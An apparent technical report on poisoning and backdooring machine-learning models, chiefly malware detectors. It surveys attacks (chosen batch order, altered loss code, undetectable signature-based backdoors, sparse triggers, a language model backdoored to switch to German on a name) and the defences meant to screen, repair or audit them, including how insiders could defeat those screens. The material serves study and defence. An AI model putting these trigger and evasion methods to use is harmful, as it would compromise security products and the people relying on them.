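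To plant a backdoor, the attackers worked out how training on images with a trigger would change the model. They then searched the genuine training data for images that would change it in nearly the same way, so the model never trained on an image with the trigger. After ten rounds of normal training on CIFAR-10 photographs, they fed the model ten batches of the selected images.

| Attack | Images with the trigger that got the attacker's label |
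|---|---|
| None | About 10%, the same as chance |
| Altered images and labels | Over 99% |
| Chosen batches, full access to the model | 91% |
| Chosen batches, substitute model only | 68% |

The last two figures are the best results for a trigger that covered the whole picture, and results varied widely between target labels. With a weaker trigger of nine white lines, the attack reached at most 34% with full access and 18% with a substitute. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same. "Ordering" does not quite describe this attack, because it also manipulates sampling, so some images could appear repeatedly and others not at all.

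Reordering training data without altering it mostly does visible damage. When Shumailov and colleagues rearranged individual images across batches, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.5% to about 30% or less. Changing only the order of whole batches lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 12 points and had almost no effect on a news-text classifier. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) tested a milder attack that controlled only a short part of the training data at the start, which lowered accuracy modestly while the model kept learning.

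The risk therefore applies mainly to neural networks trained in batches. A program such as LightGBM normally uses the whole training set to build each tree, so an attacker gains little by changing the order of the files.

### Altered loss code

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, changed only the code that computes it. During training, the altered code made temporary copies of some inputs, added a trigger, gave them the attacker's label and calculated a second loss for them. It then returned a weighted sum of both losses:

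total loss = α₀ × ordinary loss + α₁ × backdoor loss

The stored data stayed clean. The attack is called blind because the attackers did not have to see the data, watch the training or obtain the finished model. They could not tune the weights α₀ and α₁ in advance, so the code calculated them during training to balance the two tasks, and the model learned both.

The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. Its accuracy was 65.3% with or without the backdoor, but the backdoored network gave the attacker's label to 99% of images with a small pattern of pixels. They also attacked a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. It then rated 98% of reviews that mentioned a certain name as positive, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 91%. Nobody had to alter the reviews, because the name was already in them.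 A comparable tolerance in a spam filter could pass every message that mentioned a particular company.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that anyone who inspects the altered code can see the change, but they found that the tests for three popular code collections checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contained), not its values. The altered code's extra calculations also take time and memory, though teams often don't know how much a normal training run should use.

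### Backdoors that no test of the model can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if the company has only the finished model and cannot inspect the training process. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof has two versions with different conditions.

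| | Testers can only submit inputs and see answers | Testers can also read the whole model and the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with a single hidden layer and random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist: easy to compute, hard to reverse | Certain lattice problems, or a problem called planted clique, are hard |
| What the attacker changes | Adds a hidden check to the model | Only the random numbers used in training |
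| Someone who sees a triggered input | Still cannot make another | Can make as many as they like |

The hidden check that can be added to any classifier uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the key cannot find an input on which the original and altered models differ, so even a huge test set would not reveal the change. Someone who read the model might notice the check, however, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it. In a malware detector, a working file would also have to produce feature values that form a valid signature, which would probably be difficult with hashed features.

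The version of the backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who inspects the whole model applies to networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to an input flips the model's verdict. The attacker otherwise runs the correct algorithm on the correct data, so repeating the training with the same random numbers would produce the same backdoored model.

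These networks are much simpler than most neural networks in use, which adjust all their layers during training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor would survive such training. Their proof also doesn't cover LightGBM detectors that a tester can read in full.

Even where the proof applies, a company can prevent the attack without detecting it. If someone other than the person training the model supplies the random numbers, and the company can verify that the training used them, the attacker cannot hide the secret pattern in them. Examining the numbers after training would not help, because nobody can efficiently distinguish tampered numbers from honest ones.

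## Screening training examples for poison

Poisoned examples stay in the training set, where someone can find them, whereas a change to feature code leaves no bad records behind. No team can inspect 100,000 files by hand, so researchers have designed automatic screens that flag suspicious examples for removal. Each screen relies on a difference between poisoned and clean examples, and an attacker who knows the difference can try to eliminate it.

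### Examples that make the model worse

RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", comes from research on spam filters. To test each training example, the company trains a model on part of its data, trains again with the example added, and compares the two models' accuracy on files whose labels it trusts. It rejects the example if adding it lowers accuracy much more than adding a typical one does.

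Each of the 100 harmless files that made the toy company's decision tree tolerant would pass if tested alone, because adding it lowers the rare leaf's score only from 80% to 77%, which changes no verdicts. Testing by removal would also miss them, because taking one file out of the poisoned leaf leaves its score at about 16%.

Suciu and colleagues therefore built a target-aware version for a company that already knows of one misclassified file. The company draws several small samples of its training data and checks that a model trained on each one classifies this file correctly. It adds the example under test to each sample, retrains, and counts how many new models misclassify the file. If too many do, it rejects the example. It then goes through the data again with a stricter limit.

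A single example matters only when the samples are small. In a sample with one malicious and one benign file in the rare leaf, the score is 50%, and a single crafted file lowers it to 33%, which lets the malware through. But an ordinary benign file with the same features would have the same effect, so the company would reject that too. The method can help an investigation, but it cannot find a tolerance that nobody has noticed.

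### Votes among models from different periods

The micromodels defence, designed for network intrusion detectors, relies on attacks being short. The company divides its training data into periods, trains a small model on each, and has all the models vote on every training example. It treats an example as suspicious if most of the models vote against it.

Suppose the toy company's files come from ten months, with two malicious files of the rare kind in each. If an insider adds all 100 harmless files in one month, the models trained on the other nine months still treat the combination as malicious and outvote the poisoned one. But if the insider adds ten files every month, all ten models learn to tolerate the combination and the vote flags nothing.

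Suciu and colleagues tested these defences against successful StingRay attacks by fully informed attackers. An attack counted as fixed if the detector classified the target correctly again after screening. The table also shows how much of its original performance the detector kept.

| Defence | Android malware | Exploit prediction | Data-breach prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RONI | 0% fixed, 98% kept | 0% fixed, 97% kept | Ran out of time |
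| Target-aware RONI | 15% fixed, 98% kept | 40% fixed, 67% kept | 20% fixed, 96% kept |
| Micromodels | Rejected all the data | 0% fixed, 33% kept | 55% fixed, 91% kept |

RONI's failure is unsurprising because StingRay discards any crafted example that has a large effect on its own. RONI was also slow. It often timed out on the malware data, so those results cover only 97 attacks, and screening the photographs would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks for each limit.

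Micromodels did best on data breaches, where many features are measurements over time. On exploits, they identified the crafted examples but also rejected many genuine examples of exploited flaws, which ruined the predictor. The malware result may have a similar cause, because less than 5% of the apps in the Drebin data are malicious, so a model trained on one period has few malicious examples to learn from.

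### Outliers, clusters and spectral signatures

Other screens compare the examples with each other and ignore their effect on the model. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, the preprint of their study of triggers, tested three of these screens:

- An isolation forest cuts the data at random values of random features. If a few cuts are enough to separate a file from all the others, the file is an outlier.
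- Density-based clustering groups files that lie close together. Poisoned files share a trigger, so they may form a tight group of their own.
- Spectral signatures use the direction in which the data varies most. If 95 files lie near the point (0, 0) and five near (10, 10), that direction is the diagonal, and the five files stand out at its far end.

Each attack put either a conspicuous or a blended trigger into 6,000 benign files, using the 17 features that an attacker can set.

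A trigger in 17 of 2,351 features barely changes a file's position relative to the others. The team therefore trained a model on 120,000 files they knew to be clean, used SHAP to find the 32 most influential features, and screened the benign files using only those features. The table gives the range of results for LightGBM and a neural network.

| Screen | Poison removed, conspicuous triggers | Poison removed, blended trigger | Benign files discarded |
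|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | All 6,000 | 175 to 204 | 8,927 to 15,362 |
| Clustering | 2,499 to 3,825 | 1,607 to 1,610 | 93,430 to 137,597 |
| Spectral signatures | 906 to 962 | 328 to 904 | About 45,000 |

After the isolation forest removed the conspicuous poison, the retrained LightGBM detector caught over 99% of the malware with the trigger, up from between 56% and 59%. This result depended on which features the isolation forest used. When the team ran the same screen on all the features, it found only 60 to 70 poisoned files.

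Spectral signatures barely beat chance. The team removed the 15% of benign files with the highest scores, and a random 15% would have included about 900 of the 6,000 poisoned ones. The method was designed for a neural network's learned representation, which a tree-based model lacks. Clustering did worse than chance on the blended trigger, removing 27% of the poison along with about 40% of the benign files.

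The blended trigger was also the least effective one when the training data was not screened. An attacker can compensate by adding more poisoned files, although a larger group of similar files may be easier to find.

### Adding clusters from the cleanest up

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, designed a screen that needs no trusted files. It works in five steps:

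1. Fit a decision tree to the data and keep the most useful features, 16 for malware.
2. Divide the files labelled benign into clusters, which can number more than 1,000.
3. Train a model on the largest cluster and all the malicious files, on the assumption that both are clean.
4. Measure the model's error on each remaining cluster, add the 5% of clusters with the lowest error to the training data, and retrain. Repeat until the training data includes 80% of the clusters.
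5. Discard the other clusters, or "patch" them by overwriting their most important features with values from clean files.

The poisoned files should end up in the last clusters, because a model that has not learned the trigger has a high error on them. In tests on a tenth of the EMBER data, between 25% and 99% of malware with a conspicuous trigger evaded the undefended LightGBM detector, depending on the poisoning rate. Discarding the last clusters cut the evasion rate to between 6% and 21%. The rate fell to 6% or 7% when the defense discarded only those clusters whose error dropped unusually sharply once the model trained on them.

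This second rule also worked on the blended trigger. At a 4% poisoning rate, it cut evasion from 49% to 1.5%, a much better result than the isolation forest's. Patching kept false alarms lower but failed as a defence. At a 1% poisoning rate, it raised the blended trigger's success from 9% to 36%.

The screen also did well on network traffic, where discarding clusters cut the attack's success against one detector of infected computers from between 51% and 88% to 6.5% or less. But the team tested only attacks that weren't designed with the screen in mind. They point out that an attacker could build a trigger partly from unimportant features, so that the poisoned files no longer cluster together. Such a trigger would probably be weaker but harder to find.

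Wrong labels are a different problem because the poisoned files may share no trigger. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* tested six defences against its attack on antivirus labels, including spectral signatures and a filter that removes examples the model fits badly. With 100 altered copies of each target file in the training data, the attack succeeded 92% of the time without a defence and 82% to 87% with one. The researchers attribute the defences' limited effect to the poisoned files lying close to normal ones in the detectors' feature space.

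### Telling poison from genuine change

When a company retrains a model, harmless programs of a new kind can look as unusual as poisoned ones. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues tried to tell the two apart, even when the current model already has a backdoor, by adding noise to the inputs. They replaced more and more of an input's important features with values from other examples and recorded how much the model's score changed. If the input contains a trigger, enough noise destroys it and often flips the model's verdict.

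In one test on network traffic, the team kept Gmail connections out of the training data to represent genuine change. At a medium noise level, the score moved by about 225% for poisoned inputs, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. Among Android apps, the score also moved most for poisoned apps, followed by apps from unfamiliar malware families.

An older screen designed only to detect poison found 96% of the poisoned traffic but was wrong about 32% of all inputs, mostly by rejecting harmless ones. On the Gmail data, its error rate was 72%. CADE, the drift detector, could not reliably distinguish poisoned Android apps from new ones. Yudin and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the network test used only 50 inputs of each kind. The method also depends on a trigger, so it would not find poisoned files that work by resemblance.

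### Removing a backdoor after training

Some defences repair the trained model instead of changing the training data. Selective amnesia trains a neural network on random labels until it can no longer perform its task or respond to the backdoor, then retrains it for the task on clean data. In their 2024 paper, Severi and colleagues tried this on a network-traffic detector and found that the result depended on how much clean data the company had. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set did not stop the attack, 5% cut its success rate from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not stop it completely.

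*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses clean data to find the neurons (a network's computing units) that carry the backdoor. Many networks store the average and spread of the signals in each layer during training, and poisoned examples leave traces in these figures. The method trains a fresh network on clean files while forcing its signals to match the suspect network's stored figures, and identifies the neurons that change most. It then adds random noise to the suspect network and retrains it on the clean files. In every other round, it reverses the updates to those neurons to make them unlearn the backdoor.

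The paper's detailed results are weaker than the "almost 0%" attack success rate stated in its abstract. On EMBER, the repair cut the success rate of Severi and colleagues' trigger from about 99% to 15–18%, while five simpler forms of retraining had no effect. On Android apps, it cut the success rate of the *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack from 83–99.9% to 1–13%. The Android repair also worked with only 983 clean apps, equal to 1% of the training set.

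Poisoning caused only part of the EMBER problem. A network trained without poison already classified almost 90% of malware with the trigger as harmless, because the trigger consisted of feature values that strongly suggest a harmless file.

The repair also lowered accuracy on EMBER from 99% to about 96.5%, mainly because the repaired model flagged more harmless files. If nearly all the extra errors are false alarms, the model raises about five more for every 100 harmless files, which few antivirus companies could accept. Further training on clean data restored some of the lost accuracy in the Android tests. The method works only on neural networks, so it can't repair a LightGBM detector.

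### Clean data that makes poison stronger

Screens that test a batch of data on its own can miss poison that takes effect only in combination with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network already trained to read handwritten digits. They trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch.

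The network then classified 9.8% of new patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as a 7. After the team added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network made this mistake at most 0.3% of the time.

In the poisoned data, every image of a digit from 0 to 4 had both the patch and the label "7", so the network could attribute the label to the digit's shape. The clean images ruled out shape, leaving the patch as the explanation. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the error to 6.2%, so the extra data has to resemble the poisoned examples.

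Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to attributing the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples produce a strength of 3% on their own and 76% when combined with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. In an experiment of that size, a language model was trained to continue lists of numbers. When a certain name appeared, it answered in German 0% of the time without the clean data and 72% of the time with it.

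Nobody has tested this on a security model. A malware detector trained from scratch on all of a company's data would normally have plenty of clean examples for contrast, so the practical risk is in the screening. A company that trains a separate trial model on each supplier's files might see no harm in a batch that becomes harmful in the full training set. Anthropic also found in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass a screen.

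### A guarantee from voting

Certified defences limit the damage that a given amount of poison can do, whatever the poison looks like. In Deep Partition Aggregation, the company divides its training data into separate groups, trains one model on each and uses their most common prediction. Adding or deleting one file can change only one model.

Suppose the toy company trains 100 models on 1,000 files each, and 80 of them vote to flag a file while 20 vote to pass it. Each changed model can move one vote to the other side. After 29 such changes the vote is still 51 to 49, and after 30 it is tied. So the verdict stays the same after any 29 additions or deletions, or any 30 if the company flags a file when the vote is tied. If a file's contents determine its group, an edit may count as two changes because it can move the file to another group.

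In practice, the guarantees cover only a small number of changes to the training data. According to Severi and colleagues' 2024 paper, splitting the CIFAR-10 photographs into 250 groups protected half of the verdicts against only nine insertions or deletions. A guarantee against 6,000 poisoned files would require a lead of more than 12,000 votes, and therefore more than 12,000 models. If 600,000 training files were divided among them, each model would have fewer than 50. Severi and colleagues rule out certified defences for security products because they reduce accuracy too much for companies that can tolerate few false alarms.

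The guarantee is also weakest for rare combinations of features, where a tolerance is easiest to create. The toy company has only 25 files with the rare combination, so at least 75 of its 100 models would train without any examples of it. Their votes would depend on how they classify neighbouring files, and the lead could be narrow or favour the wrong label.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* tested this method, with five groups, as one of six defences. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time. Even a unanimous vote of five models withstands only two changes, and the attackers had added 100 copies per target, or about 20 per group.

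### What an insider can undo

The voting guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot choose how the company divides the data. Suppose the toy company has 2,000 malicious files from one family. A random split would put about 20 in each group, but an insider who controls the split could put them all in ten groups. The other 90 models would never see the family and might outvote the ten that did, even though every file and label was genuine. The insider could also copy one poisoned file into all 100 groups. A fixed rule that assigns files by their contents makes both changes easy to detect, because anyone with the data can repeat the split.

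Voting also gives no protection against a feature collision, because all 100 models rely on the same feature code.

The screens have similar weak points. None of these studies tested a screen against an insider who could tamper with its inputs, but how each method works suggests what would happen.

| Defence | What the insider changes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| RONI | Removes files like the protected malware from the trusted set | The harm no longer shows up as errors |
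| Micromodels | Alters the dates of poisoned files | The poison spreads over every period and wins the vote |
| Isolation forest | Changes the clean files used to select features | The screen ignores the features in the trigger |
| Adding clusters from the cleanest up | Deletes malicious files that resemble the poison | The poisoned clusters get a low error and join the training data early |
| Repair after training | Puts files with the trigger into the clean set | Retraining may teach the backdoor again |

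Nguyen and colleagues assume that the company can verify its clean files, and they leave the effect of poisoning those files to future research. In most of these cases, the insider has to change far fewer records than in the original poisoning, because a reference set is much smaller than a training set.

An insider with read access to the screen may not need to change it, because they can run it privately and adjust the poisoned files until it flags none.

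Screens also cannot flag missing records, so they would not find a tolerance for malware that a data engineer created by deleting malicious files from the training data. The voting guarantee covers deletions, but only up to half of the vote lead.

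## Auditing features and the code that computes them

A feature audit checks the feature code and its output for any tolerance that an insider built in, which screening cannot find because it examines only training records. The audit compares what each feature should measure with what the code computes, and each release with the previous one.

| Part of the audit | Tampering it can reveal | What it can miss |
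|---|---|---|
| Inventory of features, with an owner and a reason for each | Features that someone added, dropped or redefined without a stated purpose | A harmful change with a plausible reason |
| Review of code changes | Caps, exceptions, new fill values, hidden conditions | Changes inside outside libraries |
| Recomputing features with separately written code | Code that departs from its written definition | A harmful definition, or an error in both versions |
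| Collision test | Lost differences between malicious and harmless files | Collisions among files the auditor does not have |
| Detection rate for each malware family | Narrow tolerances, whatever their cause | Triggers, and families missing from the test set |
| Comparing feature distributions and importances between releases | Broad changes to data or code | Changes that affect few files |

### Inventory and code review

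The toy company's inventory might describe the number of sections as a whole number with no upper limit, and list the feature's owner, its purpose and the value the code should use when it cannot read the file. A cap of eight in the code contradicts that entry, and a reviewer can see this without knowing anything about malware.

Large companies struggle to keep such a list. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that models at Meta can use tens of thousands of features, and that staff turnover leaves engineers responsible for features they did not create. Insiders can more easily hide changes to features that nobody understands.

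A reviewer can also run the old and new code on the same sample of files and list every value that differs. A change described as a speed improvement should alter no values. If it alters the vectors of 25 files out of 100,000, the reviewer can inspect all 25. A change that affects only a file outside the sample will pass this check, so someone still has to read the code.

### Recomputation and collision tests

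Comparing old code with new code cannot reveal tampering that was already in the old version. To find it, a second team can write its own feature code from the inventory's definitions, without seeing the original, and compare the output of both versions on the same raw files. The team should also recompute the features with the copy of the code that runs on customers' computers, because a developer could cap a feature there without changing the training code.

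A small random sample is not enough. If a cap on a feature's value affects 25 files in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 has only a 22% chance of including any of them. The team should therefore recompute the features for every file, or deliberately include files with extreme values in the sample.

The second version also has to be independent in practice. If both teams use the same library to read import tables, an error in that library will give them the same wrong counts. Using different libraries avoids this but produces harmless disagreements about damaged files, which someone has to resolve.

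A collision test checks whether malicious and harmless files share feature vectors. The auditor computes vectors for all the labelled files with both the old and new code, then lists the malicious files that match a harmless one only under the new code. Some collisions are normal, so the increase from the old code to the new matters more than the total number.

With thousands of features, two files rarely have identical vectors, even if the code has erased the one difference that mattered. The auditor can therefore also change one property of a file and check that its vector changes. Adding a ninth section to a file with eight would reveal the toy company's cap, even if no file in the collection had nine.

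### A worked audit

Suppose the toy company prepares a new release with fresh training data and revised feature code. The new release is still 97% accurate on the trusted test set. The auditor calculates the detection rate for each malware family. Most rates change by a point or two, but for one family with 50 test files the rate falls from 96% to 40%, or from 48 files caught to 20. Accuracy stays the same because the new release also passes 28 harmless files that the old one wrongly flagged.

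The auditor first tests whether the problem is in the data or the code. A detector trained on the new data with the old code still catches 96% of the family, while one trained on the old data with the new code catches 40%, so the problem is in the code.

The auditor then removes one feature at a time and retrains with each version of the code, using the same data throughout.

| Feature removed | Family detected, old code | Family detected, new code |
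|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 40% |
| Number of sections | 94% | 40% |
| Entropy | 72% | 30% |
| Number of imports | 44% | 44% |
| Valid signature | 96% | 40% |

The gap disappears only when the number of imports is left out of the features, because both versions then produce identical vectors. The fault must therefore be in the code that counts imports.

The 28 newly missed files all have import tables that the parser cannot read. The old code recorded zero imports for them, but the new code fills in the average, 120, which is typical of harmless files. The developer correctly noted that the change reduces false alarms. The audit has found the cause but cannot show whether the developer meant to protect the malware. Restoring the zero would let the detector distinguish these files from harmless ones again.

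Removing features one at a time works less well when several of them carry the same information, because the model can use the others instead. It can also fail if poisoned data has taught the model a trigger of 16 features, since the remaining 15 may be enough to activate the backdoor. The auditor then has to remove features in groups, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features.

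### How many lost detections are normal

An ordinary update also loses some malware. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured this with negative flips, inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Positive flips are the reverse, and

fall in accuracy = share of negative flips − share of positive flips

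The toy release has 28 of each, so its accuracy does not move.

Ghiani and colleagues updated Android malware detectors with three months of new apps at a time. After an update, a detector could miss up to 3–6% of the malware it had previously caught, depending on the method, even when its average performance improved. A small neural network trained only on the newest apps lost 3.2% of its earlier detections, compared with 1.2% for one trained on all the data so far. At a rate of 6%, the malware family in the toy example would lose about three of its 48 detections, so a loss of 28 needs an explanation.

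Small families are harder to judge. If each detected file has a 6% chance of flipping without any tampering, about 32 of every 1,000 families with five detected files would lose two or more detections. The true number is probably higher, because files in one family resemble each other and tend to flip together.

Other families may be missing from the test set. A family that accounts for one in 100,000 malicious files has a 61% chance of not appearing among the 50,000 in the toy company's test set. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), a study of language models, suggests building a fixed set of critical cases, as software testers do. A security company could keep 50 files from every known family, however rare. These files would not reveal a trigger that none of them carries, or a tolerance for a program the company has never seen.

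Ghiani and colleagues also reduced negative flips by penalising a new model when its outputs differed from the old model's. With one training method, the penalty cut the loss of previously detected malware from 3.4% to 1.2%. Fewer ordinary flips should make tampering easier to notice. However, the penalty also ties the new model to the old one's mistakes, though less strongly than to its correct outputs, so it might carry an existing tolerance into the next release.

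### Comparing feature distributions

Automatic data validation can compare thousands of features between releases. GATE, the system that Shankar and colleagues built at Meta, summarises each feature every day with six statistics:

- the share of values that are present
- the mean
- the standard deviation
- the number of distinct values
- the share taken by the most common value
- the distance from the previous day's distribution

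It compares these figures with the past week's and averages the differences over groups of features that usually change together. It raises an alert if the result is unlike the results from similar earlier days.

Whether an audit detects tampering can depend on which statistics it compares. Suppose 500 of the toy company's 100,000 files have unreadable import tables. Replacing 0 with 120 in those files raises the mean by only 0.6 imports, but the number of files with exactly 120 imports might jump from 300 to 800.

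The team tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month and more than 20,000 features. At a setting that catches 90% of failures, GATE's precision (the share of its alerts that were correct) was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. GATE also helped engineers find a fault that had puzzled them for days. Most of the model's features looked abnormal, but the most abnormal group consisted largely of audio features, which pointed to an audio bug.

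These results have little bearing on insider tampering, because Shankar and colleagues count data as corrupted only if the model's overall performance drops. Tampering that teaches the model a narrow tolerance causes no such drop, so their definition doesn't count the tampered data as corrupted. They wanted GATE to ignore harmless faults because engineers had silenced an earlier system that raised too many false alarms.

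Another system, *Auto-Validate* (2021), learns the usual patterns of values in a table's columns. In tests on 11 prediction tasks, it detected changes to the columns in eight and raised no false alarms. It missed the most damaging change, which cut prediction quality by 78%.

Security data also changes a great deal without tampering. *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (Severi, 2024), a thesis that includes experiments on network traffic, reports an average distance of 0.24 between the original training and test data, where 0 means identical distributions. An alarm set below that level would go off constantly, and one set above it would miss poison that shifts the distributions by less. Code changes can be checked without this problem by running the old and new code on the same files, since any difference must then come from the code. This check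 does not help with poisoned data, because the poison arrives together with real changes.

Validation can also miss faults in the pipeline. Shankar and colleagues note that a fault that corrupts the training data usually corrupts the held-out test data too, so the damaged model passes its tests. An auditor who uses the altered code to compute the trusted test set's features has the same problem. The company should store the raw files so that an auditor can recompute their features with separate code.

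### Why importance scores can mislead

A sudden rise in a feature's importance can indicate a trigger, and a sudden fall can indicate that the code no longer measures something useful. But importance scores are usually averages over all files. If a feature adds 0.6 to the scores of 25 files in 100,000 and nothing to the rest, its average contribution is 0.00015. The feature will rank near the bottom, although those 25 verdicts depend on it. Calculating importance separately for each malware family would make such a feature visible.

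Importances also change for innocent reasons. If a developer adds a feature that measures nearly the same thing as an existing one, the two may split the importance score, so each looks half as important. Shankar and colleagues decided against weighting alerts by importance, partly because frequent retraining keeps changing the scores.

An attacker can also choose features that never become prominent. In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors whose features stayed outside the 100 that most strongly pushed the model toward a harmless verdict, even after poisoning. An auditor who checked only those 100 features would have missed the backdoors.

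### Measuring sparse regions

Tian and colleagues looked for features with large, nearly empty ranges of values, where poisoning works best. They divided each numerical feature's range into five equal parts and calculated a variation ratio:

variation ratio = 1 − (files in the fullest part / all files)

Suppose the number of sections in the toy company's files runs from 1 to 50, and 99,000 of the 100,000 files have ten or fewer, so the ratio is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If the fullest part of the entropy range holds 50,000 files, the ratio for entropy is 0.5. The section count makes the better trigger because four fifths of its range is almost empty. The attacker picks features with low ratios and gives each one a value that is rare but occurs in real harmless files.

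Tian and colleagues put such triggers into harmless files that least resembled other harmless files, then trained a neural network on the EMBER data. Poisoning 30 files, or 0.01% of the harmless ones, cut detection of malware with a four-feature trigger to 0.2%. With triggers chosen by Severi and colleagues' methods and files selected in the same way, the network still detected 49% to 60% of the malware containing the trigger. Accuracy on clean files stayed at about 99.3%.

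An auditor can use the same ratio to list the emptiest ranges and inspect new training files that fall into them. But the ratio is calculated for one feature at a time, so this check can miss a rare combination of common values. The evidence also comes mainly from neural networks. Poison that the team prepared on a neural network was much weaker against LightGBM, and the sparse triggers had no clear advantage there.

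As a defence, Tian and colleagues removed the empty ranges. They capped extreme values, grouped values where a feature had very many, and merged any range holding less than 8% of the files with a neighbour. With these changes, the network still caught 41.5% of the malware carrying a trigger after the team added 2,000 poisoned files. Accuracy was 99.2%, but false positives rose from 0.48% to 0.74% of harmless files. On Android apps, whose features are either present or absent, the team could only drop rare features, which improved resistance modestly.

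This defence uses the same operations, such as capping, that create feature collisions. A company that compresses its features should therefore run a collision test and check every family's detection rate afterwards.

### Monotonic classifiers

Some classifiers limit what an attacker can achieve by adding harmless-looking properties to malware. In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature's value can raise the maliciousness score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. If x′ has every value of x or a higher one, then

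g(x′) ≥ g(x)

The toy company's original rule breaks this condition, because extra imports lower the score.

The condition can also be reversed for some features. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) gives the example of a score that may only fall as an account gains followers. An attacker who wants a lower score then has to pay for more followers.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that a monotonic classifier resists any number of additions to a file if its features are also monotonic, meaning that the attacker's changes can never lower their values. Many common features are not monotonic. For example, if half of a file's 1,000 bytes have a suspicious value, adding 1,000 bytes with other values reduces that share to a quarter.

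The drawback is that the detector can no longer use evidence that a file is harmless. A harmless compressed installer with 300 imports and a piece of malware with 20 may look the same apart from their import counts. The toy company's original rule separates them, but a monotonic rule cannot give the installer a lower score for its extra imports.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured this loss of performance on Android apps over 30 months. They also designed MalSets, a monotonic detector that keeps the strongest evidence from any of an app's features instead of adding up all the evidence. The table combines their results with those of Gimenez and colleagues, who used Windows files. AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one.

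| Detector | Measure | Ordinary version | Monotonic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, EMBER features | AUC | 97.5% | 92.7% |
| Boosted trees, 40 hand-picked features | AUC | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Linear model, Android | F1 | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| LightGBM, Android | F1 | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network, Android | F1 | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets, Android | F1 | 48.1% | 38.4% |

Adding harmless code to malware did not get it past any monotonic Android detector that had caught it before. The strongest attack got at least 95% of previously caught malware past all but one of the ordinary detectors. The monotonicity constraint lowered MalSets' F1 score by a fifth, but MalSets still did better than most of the ordinary detectors.

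The benefit was smaller in Gimenez and colleagues' tests. With the EMBER features, monotonic trees resisted 73.5% of the attempts and ordinary trees 75%, because many of those features are not monotonic. With the 40 hand-picked features, the monotonic trees resisted every attempt, but the ordinary ones resisted 99%. The constraint lowered AUC by 16 points and raised measured resistance by only one point, although its guarantee also covers additions that nobody has tried.

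Detectors with narrower robustness guarantees may miss less malware. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that an earlier monotonic detector lost 13% of its detection rate on newer malware, and proposes protecting only against certain insertions and deletions in a PDF's structure.

Herzog and colleagues point out that monotonicity does not prevent poisoning. In the poisoned toy decision tree, the rare leaf scores 16% and the neighbouring leaf, for files with exactly eight sections, scores 10%. The tree still gives files with more sections the higher score, so it satisfies the constraint but lets the malware through.

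The constraint does stop triggers that consist only of additions, even if the training data is poisoned, because no addition can lower the score. An insider who controls the code could get around this by removing the constraint or by reversing a feature, so that it counts missing imports instead of present ones. An auditor can look for both changes by reading the code and by adding imports and other properties to real files to see whether any score falls.

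## Data provenance and what it can prove

An auditor can compare two releases only if the company knows exactly which files, labels and code went into each. Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from, who changed it and how. It can reveal changes made after the company signed the data. It can also help investigators trace malware that the model missed to the training examples that caused the miss, but it cannot show that those examples were harmless in the first place.

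### How a provenance record works

The provenance record starts with hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing one byte produces a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

The toy company hashes each training file together with its label, lists the hashes and digitally signs the list. Signing the whole list makes deletions detectable. If an engineer signed each file separately and later removed 16 malicious ones, the remaining signatures would all still be valid. Anyone who checks the files against a signed list will find 16 hashes without files.

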